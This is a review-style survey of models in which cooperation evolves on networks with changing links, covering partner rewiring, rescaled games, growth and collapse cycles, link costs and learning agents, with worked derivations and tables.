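When payoffs have a weak influence, growth can also lower the b/c that cooperation needs, from 9.0 to 4.6 in an eight-player example. Sheng and colleagues find that growth helps less, or even hurts, when a few newcomers arrive with many links each. For instance, when one defector joins six players who average two contacts each, growth improves the cooperator's chance if the newcomer makes two links but not if it makes three. A newcomer with more links has more influence on the others, and here the newcomer is always a defector.

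*Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (2026) extends the idea that payoffs determine contacts to games played in groups. Players contribute to shared pools, and a player's payoff sets how many groups it can belong to. Players prefer to join groups that give high payoffs and to leave those that give low ones. A low-earning cooperator may leave the group where it is exploited most, while a high-earning defector joins another one. As in the 2008 model, the highest earners gain contacts whether or not they cooperate.

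## Models that separate partner change from unequal degrees

When Poncela and colleagues restarted their finished networks, the unequal degrees left by growth could not support cooperation. In populations of fixed size whose members change partners, cooperation and inequality in degree often rise together, but here too the inequality may accompany cooperation without supporting it. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, for example, degrees were most unequal at the threshold where cooperators began to win, and less unequal where they won easily.

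The main rival explanation is that changing partners lets cooperators meet mostly other cooperators. It is easiest to state for the b/c game with averaged payoffs. Let p_C be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's contacts, and p_D the share among a defector's. A cooperator averages bp_C − c per contact and a defector bp_D, so the cooperator earns more if

p_C − p_D > c/b

With b/c = 2, the gap between the two shares must exceed 50 percentage points. If all links were random, there would be no gap and defectors would always earn more. The condition does not depend on the number of contacts or its variance. With accumulated payoffs, cooperators can also win by having more contacts than defectors, but this does not require hubs either.

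### Deriving the rescaled game

Both effects are present in the fast-linking model of Pacheco and colleagues, and a short calculation shows how large they are. Two players without a link form one at a rate α², where α is a player's eagerness to make contacts. An existing link breaks at a rate γ, which depends on the strategies of the two players. If X of the n possible links between cooperators are active, then

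dX/dt = α²(n − X) − γX

Links form as fast as they break when this is zero, so the share of possible links that are active settles at

φ = α²/(α² + γ)

The same formula applies to the other two kinds of link, each with its own γ. Because linking is much faster than copying, all three shares settle before anybody changes strategy. Among N_C cooperators and N_D defectors, a cooperator then earns on average

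(N_C − 1)φ_CC R + N_D φ_CD S

A cooperator who played against everybody would earn the same amount if the payoffs were φ_CC R and φ_CD S instead of R and S. The same holds for defectors if T is multiplied by φ_CD and P by φ_DD. Strategies therefore spread as they would in a fully mixed population playing a game with these rescaled payoffs.

*Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma* (Yoshino and Masuda, 2010) uses this model with b = 1, c = 0.5 and α = 0.15, so α² is 0.0225. The table shows the new game.

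| Link between | Breaking rate γ | Share active | Original payoff | Rescaled payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.1 | 18.4% | R = 0.5 | 0.092 |
| Cooperator and defector | 0.8 | 2.7% | S = −0.5, T = 1 | −0.014, 0.027 |
| Two defectors | 0.32 | 6.6% | P = 0 | 0 |

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma in which T is twice R. In the new game, R is more than three times T and P is still above S, which makes it a stag hunt. Cooperators win if they start at more than about 18% of the population.

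In the main example of Pacheco and colleagues, which has the same payoffs and breaking rates, cooperators needed about 37%. Players there form links more readily, with α = 0.4. The formula of Pacheco and colleagues for the advantage of cooperators, r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC, explains the difference. It can be written as

r = (p − 1)/(p + θ)

where p is how many times longer a link between cooperators lasts than a link between a cooperator and a defector, and θ is α² multiplied by the lifetime of a link between cooperators. In both examples p is 8, but θ is 0.225 in the sparser network and 1.6 in the denser one, which gives an r of 0.85 and 0.73. When players form links very easily, nearly all possible links are active, and it hardly matters that some of them break sooner. Cooperators therefore gain most from fast linking when contacts are fairly scarce.

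Fast linking can change other games too. Pacheco and colleagues describe a snowdrift game in which two cooperators share a cost of 0.8 and each receives a benefit of 1. With the links from the denser example, R becomes 0.37, T 0.17 and S 0.03, and P stays at 0. Cooperating now gives a higher payoff than defecting, whatever the other player does, so even a single cooperator can invade.

The calculation assumes that linking is much faster than strategy updating. In simulations with 100 players, however, Pacheco and colleagues found that its predictions held until strategy updates were more than about ten times as frequent as linking steps. When updates were more than about a hundred times as frequent, the population behaved as if its links were fixed.

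### More contacts or better contacts

Yoshino and Masuda wanted to know whether cooperation in this model depended on accumulated payoffs, because averaging payoffs removes most of the hubs' advantage on fixed networks. They also swapped two of the breaking rates, so that links between cooperators broke more often than links between defectors. The table applies the formula for φ to three cases in which half of 100 players cooperate. Each pair of payoffs lists the cooperator's payoff first.

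| | Pacheco and colleagues | Yoshino and Masuda | Yoshino and Masuda, rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of a cooperator | 38 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| Contacts of a defector | 25 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Cooperators among a cooperator's contacts | 78% | 87% | 70% |
| Cooperators among a defector's contacts | 34% | 30% | 13% |
| Accumulated payoffs | 10.9 and 8.3 | 3.8 and 1.4 | 0.9 and 1.4 |
| Averaged payoffs | 0.28 and 0.34 | 0.37 and 0.30 | 0.20 and 0.13 |

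In the first column, cooperators win only because they have more contacts. Their contacts are also better than the defectors', but the gap is 44 percentage points, and they would need 50 to win without that advantage. In the last column, cooperators have fewer than half as many contacts as defectors but earn more per contact. With accumulated payoffs, they would win there only if they started as more than about 71% of the population.

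In the simulations, cooperation survived with averaged payoffs, although it was slightly harder to maintain than with accumulated payoffs. It also survived with the swapped rates under both ways of counting payoffs, but over a smaller range of conditions. In each case, linking had to be fast and enough players had to cooperate at the start. The averages in the table somewhat overstate the cooperators' chances, because players compare themselves only with their contacts, and a defector with a cooperating contact is better off than a typical defector.

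The variance in degree divided by the mean was about 1 in these simulations, as in a random network. Yoshino and Masuda then made degrees much more unequal by giving each player a fixed popularity and multiplying the chance of a new link by both players' popularity. The average number of contacts stayed about the same, and so did the share of cooperators, whether payoffs were accumulated or averaged.

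This is good evidence that unequal degrees add little when linking is fast, but it comes from populations of only 100 players and averages over ten runs. A network that small cannot contain hubs as large as those in Santos and Pacheco's simulations. Popularity was also unrelated to strategy, so cooperators had no special chance of becoming hubs.

The copying rule affected cooperation more than the degrees did. Cooperation did well under the death-birth rule, but was hard to achieve when players first reproduced and then replaced a contact, as on fixed networks.

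### When the number of links stays the same

In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, cooperators can gain contacts without anyone else losing any. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) keeps the total number of links constant. A randomly chosen link breaks with a probability that depends on the strategies of the two players it connects. If it breaks, one of the two, chosen at random, links to a random new partner. Players don't seek out cooperators, and they can lose a good link by chance.

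Even so, the breaking probabilities affect how many cooperating contacts each type of player has. Once the links have settled, the ratio of a cooperator's cooperating contacts to a defector's equals the ratio of the breaking probability of a mixed link to that of a link between cooperators. If mixed links are four times as likely to break, cooperators have four times as many cooperating contacts as defectors. When nearly everybody cooperates, a cooperator earns R from each cooperating contact and a defector earns T, so cooperation resists defectors if this ratio is above T/R. The rescaled game of Pacheco and colleagues leads to the same condition, since the rescaled R exceeds the rescaled T when φ_CC/φ_CD is above T/R.

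Wu and colleagues also found that cooperators needed a smaller starting share when links between defectors broke easily. They call this counterintuitive, because defectors who leave each other are free to look for cooperators to exploit, and they suggest that the rapid switching makes the population more heterogeneous. But their calculation does not include heterogeneity, and fragile links between defectors affect its result only by reducing what defectors earn from each other. Simulations agreed with the calculation under strong selection, but under weak selection cooperation sometimes did well where the calculation predicted it would fail.

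Cooperation can rise even as degrees become equal, as in the model of Russell and colleagues, where all ties end up equally strong. If the population starts as a mixture of full cooperators and full defectors, the cooperators earn more only if their share is above c/(b − c), which is a quarter of the population at b = 5c and half at b = 3c.

Players who only imitate others cannot become more cooperative than the most cooperative player already present. Russell and colleagues added small random changes of strategy, which let players try slightly higher levels of cooperation. In a run with 11 players and b = 4c, the population first moved close to a single level and then drifted towards cooperation. With the same random changes on a fixed network where every player was connected to every other, the population moved towards defection.

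A popular cooperator can become a hub. *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022) compares several rules for changing links and strategies. It finds that if cooperators are more popular, quite different rules can produce the same core-periphery structure, with a densely linked centre and loosely attached outsiders. This supports the second step of the loop, but unequal degrees that arise this way could result from cooperation without causing it.

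### Cooperation without unequal degrees

The model in *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game* goes furthest in excluding unequal degrees as the explanation. It has 10,000 players with about four contacts each. Players who switch strategy keep only the link to the player they copied, and degrees stay close to those of a random network. Every player gains one random link every τ rounds, and cooperators and defectors follow the same rules. Yet cooperators did much better when new links came less often. They always took over up to T = 1.1 at τ = 1, up to T = 1.6 at τ = 10 and up to T = 2.2 at τ = 70.

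When new links are rare, losing old ones breaks the population into nearly isolated groups that all cooperate or all defect. Cooperators in a group earn from each other, while defectors have nobody to exploit. For example, with T = 2, a cooperator with four cooperating contacts earns 4, and a defector with four defecting contacts earns nothing. If a new link joins the two, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator still earns 4. When they compare payoffs, the defector copies the cooperator with probability (4 − 2)/(5 × 2), or 20%.

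If the new link instead joins the defector to one of the cooperator's contacts, who earns only 1, that contact may switch to defection. The contact then loses its link to its old group, so defection does not spread to the others by that route, even though no player decides to avoid a defector.

The share of cooperators over time fits this account. At large τ, it stayed constant for roughly τ rounds at a time, then jumped when new links reconnected the groups. At τ = 1, new links arrived too fast for groups to separate, and the population behaved almost as if it were fully mixed. When τ was well above 70, cooperators won over a slightly smaller range of T, because defectors had more time to overrun the cooperators in groups that were not completely isolated.

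Szolnoki and Perc call this mechanism multilevel selection, meaning that defectors do better within a group while groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors. In terms of the condition above, it is another way of making cooperators meet mostly cooperators. It probably requires payoffs to influence copying quite strongly, since Szolnoki and Perc expect it to weaken if copying becomes nearly random.

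### Links as a reward for being copied

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2008), in *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, had earlier studied a model in which unequal numbers of contacts appear to help cooperation survive. Players start on a square lattice with four contacts each, play the weak prisoner's dilemma and copy higher earners under Santos and Pacheco's rule. Whenever a player's strategy spreads to a contact, the player gains a link to a random contact of one of its contacts. Players never lose links, and defectors gain them by the same rule as cooperators. Once any player reaches a set maximum degree, nobody gains more links.

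Without new links, cooperators died out at T = 1.115. When players could add links up to a maximum of 50, some cooperators survived up to almost T = 1.5, and at T = 1.24 about 66% of players cooperated. Cooperation first fell faster than on the unchanged lattice because successful defectors gained more contacts to exploit. It recovered once cooperators had taken over the best-connected positions, for the same reason as on a fixed scale-free network.

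The final levels of cooperation come from a network that has stopped changing, so partner change cannot be sustaining cooperation. This makes the model better evidence for the third step of the loop than models in which rewiring continues. The average number of contacts also rises, which makes the test imperfect, but on fixed networks more contacts usually make cooperation harder.

Unequal degrees were not enough by themselves, however. Cooperation was highest when the maximum degree was between 50 and 70. With a much higher maximum, degrees were also very unequal, but cooperation was much lower. Szolnoki and colleagues traced the difference to the best-connected players, whom they call influential. With a maximum of 50, these players' groups of contacts overlapped, so a cooperating hub could convert a defecting hub that had weakened itself. With a maximum of 200, there were fewer influential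 players and their groups were separate, so defecting hubs lasted a long time despite their low earnings.

The researchers checked this by counting how often influential players copied each other. As the maximum degree increased, this frequency rose and fell almost exactly as cooperation did. This is a correlation, because the simulations did not add or remove links between hubs while keeping degrees the same. However, Santos and Pacheco removed links between hubs on fixed networks, and cooperation fell.

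Szolnoki and colleagues also varied the chance that a successful player gained a link. Cooperation was usually highest when this chance was below 1. A cooperator needs time to convert its new contacts before gaining more, and if links come too quickly, defectors have a small but lasting advantage. This effect almost disappeared at the highest temptations to defect.

### When broader degrees go with less cooperation

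Zhong and Qiu (2011), in *Limitation of network inhomogeneity in improving cooperation in coevolutionary dynamics*, found that the effect of inequality can change direction when players stop rewiring. They used a continuous snowdrift game, in which each player invests any amount between 0 and 1. A player who invests x against a partner who invests y receives a benefit that depends on x + y, minus a cost that depends on x. The 5,000 players started with equal degrees and added up their payoffs. Players poorer than average could rewire, some to partners who invested a lot and others to rich partners.

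Zhong and Qiu used two sets of benefit and cost functions. On a fixed network with equal degrees, the first set splits the population into players who invest about 0.8 and players who invest almost nothing, while the second drives investment down to almost nothing. The table gives long-run average investment.

| | Fixed network, equal degrees | Rewiring towards the rich | Rewiring towards generous investors |
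|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Second set | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Degree distribution (first set) | Equal | Close to exponential | Close to a random network |

Partner change helped cooperation in every case, but more so where degrees were less unequal. While players rewired, average investment fell by about 0.043 for each one-contact increase in the standard deviation of degree.

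Zhong and Qiu then let players rewire slowly before freezing the network. The longer the rewiring lasted, the more unequal the degrees became, and average investment on the frozen network rose from 0.60 after 1,000 steps to 0.75 after 30,000. Further increases in inequality did not raise investment. Inequality therefore helped cooperation on the frozen network, as it does on other fixed networks, but investment stayed well below the level it reached when players kept changing partners.

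They attribute the harm to the fact that well-connected players earn more whatever they invest. With the first set of functions, a miser who invests 0.01 earns 3.90 from a generous player who invests 0.8 and 0.07 from another miser. The generous player earns 3.39 from another generous player and 1.32 from a miser. If each has six contacts, half of them generous, the generous player earns 14.1 and the miser 11.9. If the miser has twelve such contacts, it earns 23.8, and the generous player may copy it. Players who rewire towards the rich then give the miser even more contacts. Newcomers who joined high earners similarly turned defectors into hubs in the growing networks of Poncela and colleagues.

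The comparison does not prove that unequal degrees lowered investment, because the two kinds of rewiring also differ in which partners players seek. Players who seek generous partners meet them more often, which could explain the higher investment even if degrees had no effect. To separate these effects, researchers would need to study players who seek generous partners on a network that remains very unequal, as Yoshino and Masuda did for the fast-linking model.

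### Agents that learn whom to leave

All these models build partner preferences into the rules. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2025), Fan, Leung and Turrini instead had 100 artificial agents learn these preferences in a version of the model by Pacheco and colleagues. Every agent was linked to every other at the start. The agents learned through Sarsa, a method similar to Q-learning, rather than by copying each other. Each agent learned whether to cooperate and whether to end a link based on its partner's last action, and whether to accept a new link based on its own last action. Either agent could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, and changing links earned nothing directly.

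When linking decisions were as frequent as games, the agents first learned to defect. They then learned to leave defectors and keep cooperators, which is easy to learn because it reduces losses immediately. Later, many learned tit-for-tat, cooperating with partners who had cooperated and defecting against those who had defected. Defecting became less profitable, and eventually every agent cooperated, some unconditionally and the rest by tit-for-tat.

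| Linking decisions per game | Share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | Below 20% |
| 0.001 | About 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | About 40% |
| 0.2 or more | 100% |

Weng and Lee's learning agents also cooperated least at an intermediate rewiring rate. Fan and colleagues explain the high cooperation at a rate of 0.001 by noting that agents end up with few contacts when linking is very slow. At 0.01, agents who always defected kept relatively many contacts, which seems to have held cooperation back.

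When games and linking decisions were equally frequent, agents who always cooperated had fewer contacts than the others for much of the learning period, because they had cut their links to defectors. They caught up with the tit-for-tat players only once defection had disappeared. Cooperation in this model therefore does not start with cooperators gaining contacts, which is the first step of the loop. Like Weng and Lee's agents, these agents can cooperate with one partner and defect against another, but without partner change they mostly learned to defect.

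## Newcomers who copy a successful player's contacts, and the collapse of cooperation

In most of the models so far, the contacts that cooperators gain through the feedback loop either help them or do no harm. In the two models below, cooperators also gain contacts, but these make it easier for defectors to invade. Both models describe populations with constant turnover. Players never change their strategy or drop a contact, so the network changes only when newcomers replace players who leave.

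In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011) wanted to explain why many networks grow, break apart and form again without any outside shock. In their model, one newcomer joins at each step and picks a role model from the whole population. Each player plays the b/c game with all its contacts and adds up the payoffs. Its chance of becoming the role model is proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the power of its total payoff, where δ sets the strength of selection. The newcomer adopts the role model's strategy, except for rare random switches. It then links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's contacts with probability q. Finally, a randomly chosen player leaves and its links are removed.

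A newcomer who copies a player with ten contacts, linking to that player with probability p = 0.6 and to each of the contacts with probability q = 0.85, starts with 9.1 links on average. Cavaliere and colleagues have in mind cells that divide and stay among their parent's neighbours, or new firms that seek the same business partners as a successful firm.

How dense the network becomes depends on whom newcomers copy. If payoffs don't matter, role models have k contacts on average, where k is the population mean, so a newcomer adds about p + qk links while the departing player removes k on average. Gains and losses balance when k = p/(1 − q), which is 4 in this example. But in a network of cooperators, the players with the most contacts earn the most, so newcomers copy them more often. If role models have 35 contacts on average, the population can keep an average of about 30, because 0.6 +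 0.85 × 35 ≈ 30. In a network of defectors nobody earns anything, so newcomers copy everyone equally often and the average falls back towards 4.

### One cycle of growth and collapse

Cavaliere and colleagues simulate 100 players with b/c = 3, p = 0.6, q = 0.85 and δ = 0.01. On average, one newcomer in 10,000 adopts the opposite of its role model's strategy. Most of the time nearly everybody cooperates in a densely linked network, but defectors occasionally take over briefly.

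A takeover begins when a newcomer in the dense network switches to defection. Suppose everybody has 30 contacts. A cooperator whose contacts all cooperate earns 30 × 2c = 60c, while a defector with the same contacts earns 30 × 3c = 90c, so newcomers are more likely to copy the defector. Each newcomer who does so links to most of the same cooperators, and each link costs a cooperator c. Once two thirds of everyone's contacts defect, defectors earn only 30c, but cooperators earn nothing. By then defectors are also so common that a newcomer would probably copy one even if they earned no more than cooperators.

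The network stays dense for a while after the defectors have won, because nobody drops a contact. It thins out only as players leave and newcomers arrive with fewer links. By the calculation above, the average number of contacts moves about 0.3% of the way towards 4 at each step, so half the excess over 4 is gone after roughly 230 steps, or about 140 with q = 0.75. This fits the simulations, where the network took longer to break up after the defectors' victory when p and q were higher.

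Rebuilding starts when a newcomer among the defectors switches to cooperation. It loses c on every contact and earns less than anyone else, so it often leaves before anybody copies it. If a newcomer copies it, the two are linked with probability 0.6. If they are linked and have no other contacts, each earns 2c while the defectors around them earn nothing. A third cooperator linked to both raises this to 4c each, and in a fully linked group of ten everyone earns 18c. But if one defector is linked to both members of the first pair, it earns 6c and they earn only c each, so rebuilding will probably fail.

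Cooperators therefore return slowly at first and then quickly, and the network grows as their numbers rise. In simulations with q at 0.75 and 0.9, returning cooperators formed clusters with no links to defectors. The linking rule makes this possible because a newcomer who copies a cooperator can link only to that cooperator and its contacts.

### The condition under weak selection

Cavaliere and colleagues also solved the model for weak selection. Cooperators make up more than half the population on average if

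b/c > (1 − H)/(G − H)

where G is the probability that two linked players have the same strategy, and H is the probability that one of them has the same strategy as a randomly chosen third player. Both are calculated as if payoffs did not matter. In a large population with very rare random switches, the condition becomes

b/c > (3 + 3v + v²)/(2v + v²), with v = N(1 − q)

The parameter v measures how easily links get lost when newcomers copy their role models. Two players who descend from the same role model stay linked only if every newcomer in between copied the link. When v is large, few links survive many rounds of copying, so linked players are usually close relatives with the same strategy. When v is small, links last so long that they are a poor guide to relatedness. The probability p affects all links equally and cancels out.

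The table gives the formula's values for 100 players. The second column gives the average number of contacts for p = 0.6 if payoffs don't matter. The third column compares how often two linked players have different strategies with how often a linked player and a random player do.

| q | Contacts | Linked players differ, relative to random | v | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | About 4 | 7% | 15 | 1.07 |
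| 0.99 | 30 | 57% | 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 54 | 94% | 0.1 | 15.8 |

With a b/c of 3, the condition fails only when q is above about 0.993, but in the simulations defectors already take over regularly at q = 0.75. The two results are consistent because the condition requires only that cooperators be in the majority on average, as they are in the cycle above despite the collapses. But the formula also leaves out an important effect seen in the simulations, where the cooperators' success makes their network much denser and so easier to invade. Under weak selection, a network of cooperators is no denser than a network of defectors.

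In the simulations, many combinations of p and q gave more than 75% cooperation on average when b/c was only 1.1, and many gave more than 90% when it was 1.5. Defectors were in the majority only when p was close to 0, which left cooperators almost unable to form their first pair, or when q was very high.

### Why the richest populations are unstable

Cavaliere and colleagues measure prosperity as the population's total payoff, divided by what it would earn if everyone cooperated and was linked to everyone else. At p = 0.6 and b/c = 3, cooperation was most stable around q = 0.6. Cooperators formed several separate groups there, so a defector in one group could not easily reach the others. Switches between full cooperation and full defection were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75. But players earned little because they had few contacts.

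The frequent switches at q = 0.3 probably have a different cause. Players there have fewer than one contact on average, so payoffs hardly influence whom newcomers copy, and strategies spread mostly by chance.

As q rises above 0.6, cooperators gain more contacts, each worth b − c to both players, but a defector can also reach more cooperators to exploit. Average prosperity was highest close to the value of q at which switches between cooperation and defection were most frequent. An unstable population can therefore still be rich. For example, suppose each contact between cooperators is worth 2c to each player. If cooperators have 30 contacts and defectors dominate 20% of the time, the long-run average is 0.8 × 60c = 48c per player, compared with 4c in a population that always cooperates but has only two contacts each.

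The gain disappears when q is close to 1. Defectors then also have well-connected networks, so a few cooperators can no longer form a cluster of their own, and defection lasts.

The trade-off makes density a less reliable sign of a healthy population. The long-run average number of contacts did not determine the level of cooperation, and three values of q could give the same average but different levels of cooperation and prosperity. One reason is that a network can average 15 contacts per player whether it is steady or alternates between dense and sparse periods.

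Cavaliere and colleagues see a parallel in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, whose cells build a film held together by a substance that each cell uses resources to produce. Mutants that don't produce it spread until the film breaks up, and the remaining producers can sometimes rebuild it. Cavaliere and colleagues also mention financial crises, which followed a large increase in links between institutions. The bacterial case fits the model better, because daughter cells inherit their parent's strategy and neighbours. For banks, it is much less clear which ones are the defectors, or whether others copied them.

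### Warning signs of a collapse

If a dense network can look healthy until defectors take over, an early warning would be useful. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) looked for one in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, using the same model with 100 players, b/c = 3 and p = 0.6, but without random switches of strategy. They let a network of cooperators run for 1,000 steps, added one defector, and waited until one strategy had disappeared. They did this 20,000 times for each value of q.

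Over a wide range of q, a single defector almost never took over the network. Above a threshold value of q, the chance of a takeover rose steeply, and this threshold was lower when selection was stronger. Reversing a collapse was harder, because a single cooperator added to a network of defectors was not certain to take over at any q. Restoring cooperation reliably required adding several cooperators at once.

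The researchers then tracked four signs to see whether they changed before the threshold. The idea comes from research on ecosystems, which often recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are close to a sudden change.

| Sign | Change as q approaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Speed with which cooperators eliminate the defector | Falls |
| Largest number of defectors at any time | Rises |
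| Links between cooperators, relative to links between cooperators and defectors | Falls |
| Average number of contacts | Rises |

The average number of contacts tracked q most consistently, which is unsurprising because q directly determines how many contacts newcomers copy. Under weak selection, the average was an accurate warning sign only close to the collapse, and the relative number of links between cooperators was generally the most accurate sign. All four signs worked better under strong selection. Most also worked in simulations where players occasionally switched strategy at random.

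The trends in the table are medians of 20,000 invasions for each value of q, far more than anyone observing a real community would see. The consistency test was more realistic because it used only one randomly chosen invasion per value of q, but it still compared invasions at many values of q. An observer would also need to know who defects. Cavaliere and colleagues suggest testing the warning signs on bacteria, where researchers can add defecting cells and measure how long those cells last. *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025) applied machine learning to early warnings in evolutionary games on networks and examined how selection strength, network structure and payoffs affect those warnings.

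### When the tendency to link to strangers is inherited

In the 2011 model, p and q never change, so cooperation can always return after a collapse. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) lets linking behaviour evolve. A newcomer always links to the player it copies, called its parent. It also links to each of the parent's contacts with probability q and to each of the other players, who are strangers, with probability r.

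Unlike in the b/c game, a cooperator pays a fixed cost C and gives a total benefit B, which it divides equally among its contacts, as an animal might divide its limited grooming time among others. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the condition for averaged payoffs from the previous section applies, with C/B in place of c/b. With B = 2 and C = 0.5, the share of cooperators among a cooperator's contacts must be more than 25 percentage points higher than among a defector's.

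When q and r were the same for everyone and did not change, cooperation lasted only if r was low. Links to the parent and the parent's contacts mostly join players with the same strategy, unlike links to strangers. Suppose there are 100 players, q is 0.5, and the parent has four contacts. The newcomer then inherits three links on average. With r = 0.001, it adds about 0.1 links to strangers, or 3% of its total. With r = 0.05, it adds about 4.8, or 61%. The value of q made little difference unless it was very high, when the network became so dense that cooperators again met almost everyone.

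Akçay then let newcomers inherit their parent's q and r with occasional small changes. In 200 simulations that began with r = 0.001, cooperation spread quickly. Once most players cooperated, r rose, and cooperation soon collapsed. There was no consistent change in q.

Cooperation causes r to rise because it makes almost every link worth having. Suppose that everyone cooperates, B is 2 and everyone has four contacts. If a player links to a stranger, it receives a fifth of the stranger's help, which is 0.4, and its own cost stays the same. But the stranger's four old contacts now receive 0.4 each instead of 0.5, so they lose 0.4 in total. The stranger likewise gains 0.4 at the expense of the player's old contacts. The link therefore redistributes help without increasing the total. Players who link to many strangers still get a larger share, so newcomers copy them, and the population gradually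 forms a network in which cooperation cannot last.

Akçay argues that this logic is general, because almost any additional contact is likely to be useful in a cooperative population. Cooperation is also more at risk in this model than in that of Cavaliere and colleagues. In their model, the network thins out after a collapse and cooperators can rebuild it, whereas in Akçay's, a population whose r has risen spends more of its time with little cooperation. In larger networks, cooperators and defectors could coexist for some time, as cooperators evolved a low tendency to link and defectors a high one.

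Akçay and Ilany had earlier estimated the two probabilities for real animal networks at 0.5 to 0.8 for q and 0 to 0.1 for r. Akçay notes that cooperation could evolve under these conditions for a range of payoffs. However, at an r of 0.1, a newcomer to a group of 100 would form about ten links to strangers, so the estimates do not rule out the kind of mixing that destroys cooperation in the model.

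### How link costs rescue cooperation, and at what price

On a fixed scale-free network, deducting from players' payoffs for each contact they have removes the hubs' advantage. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) reports that cooperation there drops abruptly from almost full to a much lower level as the deduction grows. In Akçay's model, the same kind of deduction can protect cooperation because it discourages players from linking to strangers.

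A new link to a cooperator with d contacts brings a benefit of B/(d + 1). With B = 2 and a cost of 0.4 per link, the link is worth making only if d is below 4. Players who keep adding links then earn less than others, so r stays low. In simulations over 100,000 generations, cooperation tended to become more common as the cost of links rose.

The same calculation explains why larger benefits can reduce cooperation. If B is 4 instead of 2, a link at a cost of 0.4 is worth making as long as the stranger has fewer than nine contacts. A higher B therefore makes cooperation more rewarding but also encourages more links to strangers. When links were moderately or very costly, cooperation rose and then fell as B increased, and r was higher at higher B. When B is higher, links must cost more for the population to remain cooperative.

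This protection can leave players worse off. Extra links only redistribute help, so link costs reduce the population's total payoff. With B = 2, C = 0.5 and a link cost of 0.4, if everyone cooperates and has three contacts, each player earns 2 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. If links are free and only 40% of players cooperate, the average is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. In Akçay's simulations with B = 2, more players cooperated at a link cost of 0.4 than with free links, but average fitness was lower. As the link cost increased from zero, average fitness first fell and then rose, presumably because players eventually kept so few links that their total link cost fell.

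Akçay describes two ways to avoid most of this loss. First, something other than cooperation can keep q high. For example, young animals may stay close to their parents and so meet the parents' companions. Any link to a stranger is then likely to pass to later generations, so it costs the lineage more, which keeps r low. Second, two cooperators can gain an extra benefit when they meet. Combined with costly links, this raised both cooperation and average fitness, but players ended up with very few contacts.

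Link costs did not prevent the collapse of cooperation in the ordinary b/c game, in which a cooperator gives b to every contact however many it has. Suppose b is 3, c is 1 and a link costs 0.5. Each link between cooperators then gives both of them a net 1.5, no matter how many links they already have. Adding such links always raises their payoffs, so r keeps rising until cooperation collapses. Link costs can therefore sustain cooperation only if a cooperator gives less to each contact as its contacts increase. Most models of the feedback loop, including the one by Cavaliere and colleagues, assume that the amount given to each contact stays the same.

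### Too many contacts, or too unequal numbers

In both models, cooperation suffers because everyone has more contacts, not because the numbers of contacts are unequal. When q is very close to 1, the network is typically a single, highly connected group that behaves like a population where everyone meets everyone. Defectors win there even if everyone has the same number of contacts, and the b/c that cooperation requires under weak selection grows without limit. In Akçay's model, links to strangers are equally likely to go to any player outside the parent's circle, so they tend to even out the numbers of contacts while they destroy cooperation.

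In the 2011 model, inequality helps make the network dense. The average number of contacts rises only because role models have more contacts than other players. If all cooperators had 30 contacts, newcomers would arrive with about 26, and the average would start to fall. The linking rule also favours hubs independently of the game, as does linking to a dropped player's contacts.

The simulations did not vary inequality while keeping the average number of contacts the same, so they cannot show whether hubs make a collapse more or less likely. They are therefore not evidence against the last step of the loop, in which unequal numbers of contacts protect cooperation. They do show a drawback of the first step, because cooperators who gain contacts without choosing them carefully can lose the separation from defectors that let them succeed.

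Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, used a different kind of model, in which pairs build up a bond by helping each other. They found that helping was stable only if individuals had relatively few others to bond with. Because helping in this model depends on reciprocity, the result is independent support for the idea that the number of contacts matters.

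Time may limit the number of contacts even when adding a link carries no penalty. In *Volatile social environments can favour investments in quality over quantity* (Aubier and Kokko, 2022), individuals divided a limited amount of help among their partners, and nobody could cheat. When deaths and other disruptions were common, evolution could favour a few strong bonds over many weak ones, because a wide circle took longer to build and many individuals died before benefiting from it.

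### Newcomers who try to avoid defectors

Newcomers in these models do not try to find out who cooperates. Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Cascades and the Collapse of Cooperation*, extended the 2011 model by letting newcomers judge the role model and each of its contacts before linking to them. A newcomer sees a noisy signal about each player and accepts the player if the signal is below a threshold. The table gives the chances of acceptance under the distributions they used.

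| Threshold | Chance of accepting a cooperator | Chance of accepting a defector |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (strict) | 24% | 2% |
| 0 | 76% | 24% |
| 1 (lenient) | 98% | 76% |

When selection was weak, cooperation was highest if newcomers were lenient, because they then missed few cooperators. When it was strong, they had to be strict. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 8, a defector with ten cooperating contacts earns 100, while a cooperator with the same contacts earns 20. At a selection strength of δ = 0.001, newcomers are only about 8% more likely to copy the defector. At δ = 0.1, they are about 2,000 times more likely to, so one mistaken link can make the network collapse.

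Yang and colleagues also let newcomers treat popularity as a sign of good character. If a player had more contacts than average, a newcomer might link to it even when its own signal was unfavourable. A mistaken link to a defector then makes that defector more popular, which encourages later newcomers to repeat the mistake. Cooperation fell as newcomers gave more weight to popularity, especially under strong selection. A preference for popular players also produces hubs in many growing networks, but here it increases both links to defectors and the total number of links.

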